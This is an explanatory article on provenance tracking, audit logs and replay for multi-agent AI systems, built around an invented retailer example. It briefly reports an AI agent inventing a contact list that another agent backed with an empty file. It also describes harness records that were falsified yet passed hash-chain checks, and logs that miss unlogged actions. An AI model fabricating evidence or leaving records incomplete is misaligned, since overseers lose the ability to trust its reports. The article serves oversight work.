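# Provenance Tracking for Multi-Agent AI Systems: Tracing and Reversing What Each Agent Did

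## What it takes to trace and undo one agent's action

Provenance tracking for multi-agent AI systems means keeping records that show an operator how a piece of data or the state of a system came about, including which inputs were used, what activity produced it and who carried it out. An agent here is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it act, for instance by editing a file or placing an order. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and can log both. When several agents work on the same systems, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an error can pass from agent to agent before a person notices it. The operator then wants to find the source of the error and correct its effects.

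For *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted firms in insurance, finance and online marketplaces. They had yet to see a firm deliberately connect agents across its business functions, but they did see agents interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Even accidental contact can cause trouble. In mid-2025, in a public experiment called the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them there was none. A tag showing who created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished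 it from a real contact list.

### The retailer example

A small invented example illustrates the difficulties. A retailer uses three agents and its supplier uses one, and the events take place within about a day.

| Event | What happens | Where an ordinary log would show it |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | A forecast agent misreads a report and writes "reorder 500" instead of 50 | Inventory database |
| e2 | A purchasing agent orders 500 units | Purchasing system |
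| e3 | The supplier's order agent accepts and charges the retailer | Supplier's own system |
| e4 | A pricing agent sees 500 units due and cuts the price | Pricing system |
| e5 | A customer buys at that price | Online shop |
| e6 | A person correctly edits the pack size in the same inventory row | Inventory database |

The damage runs from e1 to e5. The last event is good work in the same row as the original error, so a careless repair of the row would destroy that work.

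### Four questions inside "accountability"

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a security guide, gives accountability a class of risk of its own, next to privilege, design, behaviour and structure. The word covers at least four questions:

- Which agent made the change?
- What led it to do so?
- Who authorised it?
- Can anyone reverse it?

If the inventory database logs that the forecast agent set the reorder field to 500, the log identifies which agent made the change but lacks the other information needed to trace and undo it.

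The mistake could have several causes. The report may have been ambiguous, the harness may have cut off part of it before the model received it, or the model may have misread a clean report. Each of these would leave the same 500 in the database. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes along these lines, into contextual factors, system factors and "cognitive errors", a term for observable flaws in behaviour that does not imply a human-like mind. The forecast agent's slip would count as an error of understanding. To tell the explanations apart, an investigator needs the prompts, the outside information that reached the model, any reasoning trace, and the exact versions of the model and harness. The reasoning trace is weak evidence by itself, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

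An action can be authorised and still be wrong. If the purchasing agent had standing permission to order up to 1,000 units, e2 was such an action. Some records of authority are also stronger evidence than others. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that promises that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the separately written logs of the agent, the mail gateway and the authorisation server, which issues permissions, are consistent, and a named user had approved that attachment for that recipient four seconds before delivery. For another email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the authorisation server held no permission that covered it. If the server's log is complete, that email breaks the firm's policy. The confirmation shows only that something happened in an interface under someone's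 account, and even a proper permission does not show what the person understood when granting it.

If the retailer saved the row's earlier contents, it could reverse the change with a rollback, which restores the row to its state before e1. That would also erase the pack-size edit of e6. The charge in e3 lies outside the retailer's database, so it calls for compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund. The customer in e5 may keep the bargain. Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, which helps with repair as well as explanation. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent or roll back its work, because without it they can approve actions but cannot meaningfully intervene.

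*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead sets five conditions for a defensible audit, covering the action, its context, its compliance with policy, the party responsible and the integrity of the evidence. It argues that each can fail while the others hold. None of the five requires that an action be reversible. The paper's "action recoverability" means that an auditor can reconstruct an action from the record, so a retailer with a perfect record of e3 would still have to ask the supplier for its money back.

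### Why ordinary logs fall short

An application log is a list of messages that a program writes for the people who maintain it. The retailer has separate logs for inventory, purchasing, pricing and the shop, and the supplier keeps its own. The logs weren't designed to be read together. Order numbers in one may not match anything in another, and their clocks may not be synchronized. Agents add a similar problem, because the information an investigator needs is spread across the separate contexts of several models.

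Shared accounts make an action harder to trace. If all three of the retailer's agents reach the inventory database through one service account, an account that belongs to software instead of a person, then the entry for e1 names only that account, and any of the three could have made the change. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) found that 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under human identities, and 68% could not clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity. Aembit, which sells access controls for such software, commissioned the survey. If the forecast agent had used the login of the employee who later edited the pack size, the log would list the error and the good edit under the same name. In the email case from Zhao and colleagues, the gateway shows four emails with attachments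 from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. Because the account is shared, nobody can establish who sent the fourth.

For repair, the most serious gap is the missing link from a cause to its effect. The purchasing system records an order for 500 units but holds no pointer to the inventory field that the purchasing agent read, or to the version of that field that e1 produced. An investigator can sort all six events by time, but sequence is poor evidence of dependence. For example, e5 and e6 both come after e4, but only the sale is related to the price cut. Delegation creates the same gap. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows agent B calling an outside service but not that agent A had started the task.

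Some designs add the link. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes an auditing system for groups of agents that requires each command to cite what it relied on and rejects commands that cite nothing. Standard agent logs have no field for such citations. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) introduces PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that offers a general vocabulary for links between data, activities and responsible parties. But a citation that an agent writes about itself is only that agent's account, and the purchasing agent could cite the wrong row.

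### Making alteration visible

A well-linked log is of little use if someone can secretly change it later. For example, an employee might change the entry for e1 to "reorder 50" to shift the blame to the purchasing agent. Several cryptographic tools address this problem, and they build on one another.

Tracing and undoing an agent's action start from an event log, an ordered list of what happened. The log is append-only, meaning new lines go only at the end. For example, line 1 might read "forecast agent sets reorder to 500" and line 2 "purchasing agent orders 500". In event sourcing, the system also computes its current state from this log. However, whoever administers the storage can often break the append-only rule.

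A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, called its hash or digest. The US standards agency NIST calls its hash functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a given digest, or two different texts that produce the same one. Any change to the text almost certainly changes the digest. For example, using made-up four-character digests, "reorder 500" might give 7c1e and "reorder 50" might give b209.

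In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two texts end to end:

h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e1), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e2), and so on to h₆ = H(h₅ ‖ e6)

Here h₀ is an agreed starting value. If someone changes the 500 in e1 to 50, the stored h₁ no longer matches. If they recompute h₁, then h₂ no longer matches, and so on down the list until they have recomputed every hash. A person who controls the whole file can do this and produce a chain that passes the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an agent authorisation system whose audit log works this way, therefore lets operators fetch the latest hash and store it in an outside append-only medium. If the supplier held a copy of the original h₆, the h₆ in the rewritten chain would not match it.

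In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey added a secret key that changes with every entry. The logging machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for the entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. An intruder who takes over after e4 finds only the key for e5 and cannot recover the earlier keys needed to forge e1 to e4. The intruder can delete those entries, but a trusted machine that knows the original key will notice the next time the two machines communicate. From e5 onwards the intruder can write anything to the log, and Schneier and Kelsey say no security measure can prevent this.

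A digital signature ties a record to a key. The supplier signs "500 units accepted, account charged" with a private key that it alone holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* says signatures are used to detect unauthorised changes, authenticate the signatory, and give the recipient evidence that will convince a third party. The supplier could not easily deny e3 afterwards. If several agents share one signing key, the signature identifies the key but not which agent used it.

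Checking a long chain from the start is slow, and it means handing over every entry's hash. A Merkle tree avoids both. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. For the retailer's six events the tree has this shape:

```
             root
            /    \
           s      r
          / \    / \
         /   \  e5  e6
        p     q
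       / \   / \
      e1 e2 e3 e4
```

To show the supplier that e2 is in the log, the retailer sends e2, the hash of e1, and the hashes q and r. The supplier computes p from the first two, then s, then the root, and compares it with the root it already holds. The same proof for a log of a million entries needs only about twenty hashes. The tree can also show that events were added to a log without changing the earlier ones. The root after e4 was s, so a supplier that kept s needs only r to confirm that the six-event log extends the four-event one. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define both proofs for public logs of website certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. They also warn that a dishonest log operator can show different clients different versions of the log, each of which passes its own checks.

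How far any of this convinces an outsider depends on who holds the keys and the copies. A trust boundary is the point past which one party no longer controls the systems and records, or can no longer vouch for them. There is one between e2 and e3, because the retailer can vouch for the order it sent but not for what the supplier's agent did with it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside its operator's own trust domain may make tampering evident, but outsiders must still trust the operator.

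### An unaltered record and a true one

If a later hash is stored safely, a hash chain proves that nobody has changed an entry since it was added to the chain, but not that the entry was true when written. In the retailer's case, the entry "forecast agent sets reorder to 500" accurately records what the agent did, although the number was a mistake. If the harness had instead logged that the report itself contained the figure 500, the entry would be false, and the chain would preserve it just as well.

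*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hash chain can verify a false record. The study added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs aider omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Records can also be wrong without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If a reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects it and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Run as released with one vendor's model, it left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

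Careful reading did not make up for this. When some records contained one subtle alteration, one model examiner flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the clean ones. Dai and colleagues got far better results by keeping a second record of each run. A separate process, outside the harness's control, logged the traffic between harness and model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. They compared this log with the harness's record in both directions, under rules fixed in advance, and caught 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the rates may not carry over to long-running business agents. The principle still applies to the retailer. A log of model traffic would hold both the report as the forecast agent received it and the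 "reorder 500" that came back, which is enough to expose the misreading. Dai and colleagues also audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The hardest fault to rule out is an action missing from the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system for agents, protects the events that reach the recorder but expressly does not aim to guarantee that all of them do. Zhao and colleagues prove that signatures cannot solve this problem. Two months could have identical signed logs even if the purchasing agent placed an unapproved, unlogged order in one of them and did only what its log shows in the other. Anyone who reads only those logs must reach the same verdict on both months, so they can never safely certify that a person approved every order. Refuting that claim is easier, because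 it takes only one authenticated order with no approval in a complete approval log. To support the claim, the retailer needs a record that the agent does not write and that no order can bypass. For orders to a given supplier, that supplier's list of orders received would be enough, if the supplier is willing to share it.

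## What provenance standards record about agents

Even a supplier willing to share its list of orders may describe them in terms that don't match the retailer's records. The same order might appear as a row update in the inventory database, a requisition in the purchasing system and an acceptance in the supplier's system. Software can combine such records more easily if they share a vocabulary. PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard, provides a vocabulary for the origins of data, and OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides one for the activity of running software. They come from different fields and record different links between the same events.

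### The PROV data model

PROV dates from April 2013, long before agents built on language models. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three core classes. An Entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An Activity takes place over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. A PROV Agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another PROV Agent's activity. People, companies and programs can all be PROV Agents, so the class covers the retailer, its purchasing agent and the employee who edits the pack size.

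Six relations connect the classes in most of what follows:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(activity, entity) | The activity began to make use of the entity |
| wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity) | The activity finished producing the entity |
| wasInformedBy(later activity, earlier activity) | The later activity used something, left unnamed, that the earlier one produced |
| wasAssociatedWith(activity, PROV Agent) | The PROV Agent had a role in the activity |
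| wasAttributedTo(entity, PROV Agent) | The PROV Agent bears some responsibility for the entity |
| actedOnBehalfOf(delegate, responsible party) | The delegate acted for the other party, which keeps some responsibility for the outcome |

The names are in the past tense because PROV describes only what has already happened.

An inventory row changes over time, while a PROV entity has fixed aspects. Gil and Miles deal with this by treating each version of a changing thing as an entity of its own. The row before e1 is therefore one entity (row_v1) and the row after e1 is another (row_v2). In PROV's text notation, the forecast agent's error and the purchasing agent's order look like this:

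```
entity(report)
entity(row_v1)
entity(row_v2, [ex:reorder="500"])
entity(order,  [ex:units="500"])
activity(e1)
activity(e2)
agent(forecast,   [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(purchasing, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(retailer,   [prov:type='prov:Organization'])

used(e1, report, -)
used(e1, row_v1, -)
wasGeneratedBy(row_v2, e1, -)
wasAssociatedWith(e1, forecast, -)
wasAttributedTo(row_v2, forecast)

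used(e2, row_v2, -)
wasGeneratedBy(order, e2, -)
wasAssociatedWith(e2, purchasing, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(purchasing, retailer, e2)
wasInformedBy(e2, e1)
```

Each dash stands for an optional detail, such as a time, that the example leaves out. The prefix "ex:" marks the retailer's additions to the standard.

To find the source of the order, an investigator starts at the order and follows the statements backwards. Activity e2 generated the order, e2 used row_v2, e1 generated row_v2, and e1 used the report:

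order → e2 → row_v2 → e1 → report

This supplies the link that the retailer's ordinary logs lacked, from the order to the exact version of the row behind it.

An investigator can also follow the statements forwards, from row_v2 to everything that used it, to find what else the error may have damaged. The results depend on what the retailer recorded as an entity. The pack-size edit in e6 used row_v2 to produce row_v3, so a forward search would list that good edit among the consequences of the error. PROV also allows each field to be a separate entity. If the retailer had recorded fields that way, the pack size would have its own history and the search would leave out the edit.

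A path through the graph from an output back to an input also doesn't establish that the output derives from the input. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used that paint and generated the painting, but nobody would normally say that the painting derives from the paint. PROV has a separate relation for derivation, wasDerivedFrom, but doesn't specify how to establish that it holds. If the purchasing agent read ten rows before it placed one order, a log of what it read would give ten "used" statements without showing which rows, if any, caused the order.

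PROV also defines delegation loosely. Delegation means assigning authority and responsibility to someone, but Moreau and Missier intend the relation to cover both a contract and a representative who acts on their own initiative out of altruism. So the actedOnBehalfOf statement above identifies the retailer as the party behind the order but doesn't show that anyone gave permission for it. The retailer could record the standing permission for up to 1,000 units as another entity that e2 used, but it would have to invent its own attributes for the limit and the expiry date.

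Finally, the trace stops at the report and does not reveal the misreading. The statements would be identical if the report had contained the figure 500. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for agents, sorts the relations such records need by how well PROV covers them. Use, generation and derivation carry over unchanged. Others, such as one event triggering another, exist in PROV in a weaker form than agents require. PROV does not directly express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim, because that depends on comparing their contents. An investigator needs the text the model received and the text it returned to establish, for example, that "the report contradicts row_v2".

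### PROV-AGENT

Some agent frameworks already save prompts and responses, but usually apart from the data about the rest of the work, so an investigator cannot trace a model's reply to its later effects. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to record both kinds of data in one graph. It is designed for scientific workflows and borrows terms from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data.

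Five of the new classes describe an agent's action. Applied to e1, they would be:

| Class | Type in PROV | Instance in e1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | PROV Agent | The forecast agent |
| AgentTool | Activity | One run of the tool that writes to the inventory row |
| AIModelInvocation | Activity | The call to the model |
| Prompt | Entity | The text sent to the model, including the report |
| ResponseData | Entity | The reply, "reorder 500" |

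The model call used the prompt and generated the response. The relation wasAttributedTo connects the response to the forecast agent, and wasInformedBy links the tool run to the model call. Another class, AIModel, holds the model's name, provider and settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Ordinary tasks and data files also have their own classes.

With these links, an investigator could read the forecast agent's prompt alongside its reply and tell whether the model misread the report or the harness had cut the report short.

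Souza and colleagues built the capture into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. It works as follows:

1. When the MCP server that offers the tools starts, Flowcept creates an AIAgent record with an identifier and a name.
2. The developer places a decorator above each tool function. A decorator is a line of Python that wraps a function in extra code, and this one records the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs and links them to the agent.
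3. The developer also puts a wrapper around the model object. It records each prompt and response, the model's details and, optionally, the response time.
4. Where a tool depends on a model's reply, Flowcept adds the wasInformedBy link.
5. The records stream to a central service, which converts their different formats into the common model and stores them in one database.

In the published code example, the tool function calls the model, so the tool call and the model call are recorded in the same place. In many business agents, the model's reply instead contains a tool call, which the harness then runs. The PROV-AGENT classes can describe that arrangement, but the example does not include it.

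The demonstration concerns a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors collect data on each layer as it prints. A physics model running on a supercomputer predicts the results of different settings for the next layer, and another program scores them. An agent sends the scores to a language model, GPT-4o, and picks a setting. Each decision feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so an early mistake can affect many later decisions.

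Souza and colleagues want the graph to answer four questions:

- What input data led an agent to a particular decision?
- How did that decision influence the rest of the workflow?
- Which later outputs did a specific agent interaction affect?
- Where did erroneous data originate, and through which decisions or tasks did it spread?

They illustrate these with five example queries. One starts from a strange decision at layer 2, traces it to the tool run that produced it and then to the model call, and returns the prompt and the response. Another starts from a faulty decision and searches in both directions, back through the model's response and the physics results to the sensor data, and forward to the layers that the decision affected. For the retailer, the same query would lead from the 500-unit order back to the report and forward to the price cut, if the graph also included the pricing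 agent's reads.

Souza and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary. The live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development, so they ran the queries on a workflow that mimics the real one. The queries show that the graph contains the paths an investigator would want. The researchers report no count of the model calls or tool runs the system missed. They also report no test in which someone had to find an unknown fault, as the error queries start from a bad decision that a person has already identified.

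The implementation also records only an agent's identifier and name, although the data model can store more, such as the version of each tool. If a developer had changed the inventory tool the evening before e1, the forecast agent would have the same identifier and name in the records from before and after the change, so an investigator would have to look elsewhere for it.

### Traces and spans

Engineers who run software across many machines use distributed tracing to follow a request from one service to the next. The basic unit is a span, the record of one operation. It has a name, a start and end time, fields called attributes, and usually a pointer to its parent, the span of the operation that called it. Spans that share a trace identifier form a trace, typically a tree. OpenTelemetry standardises these records, and its "semantic conventions" fix the names of common operations and attributes.

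OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover creating an agent, invoking it and running its tools. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each call to a model. If the retailer's agents run separately, the first two events might produce these traces:

```
Trace A
  invoke_agent forecast
    chat                             (model call)
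    execute_tool write_inventory     e1

Trace B
  invoke_agent purchasing
    execute_tool read_inventory
    chat                             (model call)
    execute_tool place_order         e2
```

Each trace lists steps in sequence with times, but nothing connects the traces because the forecast agent never called the purchasing agent. It changed a row that the purchasing agent later read. An ordinary trace cannot express this connection because its parent pointers follow calls between programs. PROV can express it through row_v2 because its statements follow data.

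If a scheduling program had started both agents as part of one job, the two branches would appear in the same trace, but the tree would still not show that one agent had used the other's output. OpenTelemetry allows links between spans in separate branches or traces. To add one here, the purchasing agent's harness would need the identifier of the span for e1, so the retailer would have to store that identifier with the row. The trace could also break at e3, because the supplier decides whether to keep the retailer's trace identifier.

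The conventions have fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, which instrumentation should fill in when the information is available. Recording prompts, replies, system instructions and tool definitions is opt-in. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, and it allows the recording software to filter or shorten them. With the default settings, the trace for e1 could show which model the forecast agent called, how long the call took and how many tokens it used, but not the report or the reply. If the retailer turned on message capture, it would have both, as well as the purchasing agent's messages, which include the results of its tool calls and so the figure 500 as that agent read it. An investigator could then connect the two traces by hand.

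Even required fields can be inaccurate. For example, the provider field names the model's supplier based on the information available to the recording software. That name may be wrong because some hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to another company's model.

The agent conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development", so names and definitions can still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the AI infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry, that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that this repository had no official release as of 21 August. Before the move, the only stable fields in the agent-span conventions were the error type, server address and server port, none of which identifies an agent or describes what it did.

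The database vendor Greptime (2026) lists revisions in five consecutive versions, from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", and later versions added tool definitions, MCP and a span for whole workflows. To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry asks recording software built for version 1.36 or earlier to keep its old output by default and to offer a setting that switches to the latest version. The retailer's forecast agent could use the old field name while its purchasing agent used the new one, and a search for either name would miss the other agent's records without producing an error.

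### Which questions each format can answer

For the change in e1, assume that the capture worked and that each agent has its own identity. The answers to the four questions about accountability would then be:

| Question | PROV | PROV-AGENT | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent made the change? | The forecast agent | The forecast agent, by ID and name | The forecast agent, with its version if available |
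| What led it to do so? | It used the report and row_v1 | It also received this prompt and gave this reply | It called a model, then a tool; prompt and reply only if switched on |
| Who authorised it? | A responsible party, if someone added one | The same PROV relation is available, but the demonstration has no approval step | No dedicated field in the agent conventions |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Identifies the earlier version of the row | May hold the earlier value among the tool's inputs | No dedicated field for the earlier value |

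The formats do best on the first two questions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that even there they miss the agent's reasoning, which their designers did not set out to capture and which nobody can in general reconstruct faithfully from saved states. The paper proposes recording the reasoning as structured data while the agent works. The record would be easier to search, but it would still be the model's own account of its reasoning.

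The retailer could use both standards together. Moreau and Missier designed PROV so that different systems could export their records into a common form. A converter could turn each span into a PROV activity and each agent identifier into a PROV Agent. The converter could not add the link from e2 to row_v2 unless some system had recorded which version of the row the purchasing agent read.

### What a shared vocabulary leaves open

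A format only helps if software observes the event and records it. In its guide to the project's parts, OpenTelemetry (2026) distinguishes instrumentation, the code that watches a program, from the conventions, which give the developers who write that code a shared way to describe what they see. Agent frameworks differ internally, so developers have to instrument them one at a time. They find places to attach the code, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and update it whenever the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework. The project has been testing a team of agents that does much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code. A tool called Weaver checks the output against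 the conventions. This can catch a misnamed field, but a correctly named field can still contain the wrong value.

PROV also allows gaps, because most details in its statements are optional. Moreau and Missier give an example of a valid statement that records when an entity came into existence without identifying the activity that produced it. The retailer could record only that row_v2 appeared at 09:14, which would follow the standard but be of little use to an investigator. It could also state that the purchasing agent had used a price list when it had used the inventory row. A companion specification contains rules for checking that PROV statements are consistent with one another, but a false statement can pass these checks.

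For this reason, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), a pilot study of what an auditor can recover from the records of different vendors' agent software, excludes both standards from what it measures. The standards define what software should capture and in what form, but an operator has to test on its own records whether someone can later reconstruct a particular decision from the captured data. For instance, SWE-agent's missing tool calls would also be missing from a trace built from SWE-agent's own records.

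Neither PROV nor OpenTelemetry has an operation for undoing an action, and PROV-AGENT does not add one. PROV's closest relation is wasInvalidatedBy, which records that an activity ended an entity. If the retailer persuaded the supplier to cancel the order, it could then record wasInvalidatedBy(order, cancellation, -). In OpenTelemetry, the cancellation would be another tool span with the same fields as the purchase. To restore the inventory row, the retailer would need the contents of row_v1, but the PROV statements above give only its name.

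## Agents built on an event log, and what replay can reproduce

Event sourcing, which computes the current state from the event log, can supply those contents even if nobody saved a copy of the row. If Sₙ is the state after n events and eₙ is the nth event, then:

Sₙ = f(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

The function f takes the previous state and one event and returns the next state. A fold applies f to each event in the log in order, starting from a state S₀. If f is pure, meaning that its output depends only on its two inputs, folding the same log from the same S₀ always gives the same result.

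Suppose the inventory row starts with a reorder quantity of 0 and a pack size of 10, and e6 corrects the pack size to 12. Folding the six events gives:

| State | Last event applied | Reorder | Pack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₀ | None | 0 | 10 |
| S₁ | e1, the forecast agent's error | 500 | 10 |
| S₂ to S₅ | e2 to e5, which don't touch the row | 500 | 10 |
| S₆ | e6, the pack-size edit | 500 | 12 |

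To find the row's state just before e1, the software stops the fold at the event preceding e1. This short log has no earlier event, so that state is S₀. Restoring all of S₀ would be a rollback and would lose the pack-size edit.

Each event has to contain the value it sets, as in "set reorder to 500". If an event were recorded as "set reorder to the forecast agent's answer", replaying it would require calling the model again. Event-sourced agent runtimes therefore record every model answer and tool result as an event, and during replay they read these from the log instead of repeating the calls.

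### ActiveGraph

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source runtime built this way. Its state is a graph of objects and the relations between them, for example a company, a claim about the company and the document that supports the claim. Pieces of code called behaviours run when the graph changes in a way that matches their conditions, without a central script to direct them. When a behaviour runs, it may call a model or a tool, and it adds new events to the log.

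Every event has an identifier, a type, a payload, a timestamp and two fields that matter for tracing. The "actor" field names whoever produced the event, and "caused_by" points to the event that triggered it. With made-up event types, the retailer's first two events might look like this:

```
id: evt_101    type: row.changed     actor: forecast
caused_by: evt_100                   payload: reorder = 500

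id: evt_102    type: order.placed    actor: purchasing
caused_by: evt_101                   payload: units = 500
```

Here evt_100 is the arrival of the report, and the second caused_by field links the order to the change in the row. But caused_by identifies only the trigger. If a nightly timer had started the purchasing agent, the field would point to the timer, and an investigator would have to look for the figure 500 in the agent's recorded prompt.

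Besides folding the recorded events, replay can run the behaviours again and check that they produce the same events. For this to work, behaviours must follow what Nakajima calls a determinism contract. A behaviour may not read the clock, draw random numbers or create random identifiers by itself. It gets times from the recorded events and identifiers from the runtime. It may reach the outside world only through ActiveGraph's model and tool functions, and it may not rely on global variables that change between runs.

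A model call breaks this contract the first time it happens, because the same prompt can produce different answers. ActiveGraph allows this and applies the contract only to replay, where a cache supplies the recorded answer:

1. The runtime computes a hash of the whole request, including the system message, user messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format.
2. It looks in the log for a recorded answer to a request with the same hash.
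3. If it finds one, it returns that answer without calling the model.

For tools, the key is the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. The paper doesn't discuss the problem of calls that share a key but should return different values, such as the purchasing agent's reads of the inventory row before and after e1.

The runtime offers two modes of replay. Permissive mode, the default, makes a live call whenever a request has no match. For example, if a developer rewords the forecast agent's prompt, the hash changes and the runtime calls the model again. Strict mode compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops with an error at the first difference. ActiveGraph does not check in advance that behaviours obey the contract, so strict replay is also how a developer finds violations, such as a behaviour that reads the clock.

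Nakajima demonstrates ActiveGraph on a research task about three companies, in which behaviours write questions, search documents, extract claims and draft investment memos. The run produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. An investigator can trace any claim in a memo back to the behaviour that created it and the model request behind it. The demonstration runs offline and takes all its model and tool responses from saved files, even the first time. Two runs produced byte-for-byte identical logs, which shows that ActiveGraph's own code is repeatable, but not that a live model would be. Nakajima's claims are about architecture, and the paper reports no gain in task performance.

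ActiveGraph replays a log from the beginning and cannot yet compact it, so replay gets slower as the log grows. Nakajima also leaves open how to order events when several machines write at once, which is likely in a business with many agents.

### Forking a run to ask what would have happened

A fork copies a run's events up to a chosen point and then continues with its own log. ActiveGraph reuses recorded answers for the copied part, so a fork at step 150 of a 200-step run makes new model calls only from step 150 onwards. The copied events keep their identifiers, so anyone can check that the two runs share them. A comparison tool lists the objects and relations that differ between the runs.

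The retailer could fork its log just before e1, give the forecast agent a clearer version of the report and let the agents continue. It would need to replace the purchasing tool with a dummy, or the fork might send the supplier a real order. If the fork ordered 50 units, the report's original wording might explain the different result. But the model might also have answered 50 on a second attempt with the original report, so the retailer would need to run several forks with each version. Tests that assign blame by changing one step depend on the same kind of comparison.

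Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, later examined whether ActiveGraph's claims hold, using 5,540 public logs from an experiment with simulated players. The word "replay", the paper argues, can mean seven different things, from reproducing the same bytes to leaving the outside world in the same condition. Nakajima checked three of the possible claims at every point where someone could cut one of the logs:

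| Claim about the cut | Holds | Holds on a condition | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The events before it fold to the correct state | 317,296 | 0 | 0 |
| A new run can safely continue from it | 160,076 | 120,969 | 36,251 |
| The outside world is as if the later events had never happened | 150,230 | 24,172 | 142,894 |

The first row confirms that folding a fixed log is reliable. The failures in the second row are cuts between a model request and its answer, where the log cannot show whether the call finished. The conditional cuts come after at least one recorded answer, and a new run from there is safe only if it uses the recorded answers instead of repeating the calls. All the unconditional successes are cuts before the first model request, so they provide little evidence about forking an agent partway through its work.

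The logs also contained 121 actual forks, whose 16,625 copied events matched the originals in every field compared. None of these forks came after a model call either, so Nakajima built a separate offline test with one recorded call before the fork. The fork used the recorded answer and made no second call. This shows the mechanism can work, but the test covers only one case with a simulated model, and all the evidence comes from ActiveGraph and related software.

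Nakajima also found that the log can depend on the order in which behaviours run. If the retailer had a second pricing agent and both set a price when new stock was due, the last one to write would determine the price. ActiveGraph processes events and behaviours in a fixed order, so the same agent would write last in every replay and the conflict would stay hidden. It could appear if a developer later let the two agents run in parallel. Checking that agents write to different fields doesn't rule out such conflicts, because one agent may read a value before or after another changes it.

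### Why the model may answer differently next time

Replaying e1 gives 500 every time, because 500 is in the log. To find out whether the forecast agent would misread the report again, the retailer has to re-execute the step with a live call to the model. The new answer may differ even if the prompt is the same.

Repeating a model call can give a different answer, partly by design. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but on most shared servers the answers can still differ.

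The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the graphics chip (GPU) divides up its sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the chip computes (a + b) + (c + d) for a batch of one but adds the four numbers from left to right for a batch of four. The forecast agent's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the server at that moment.

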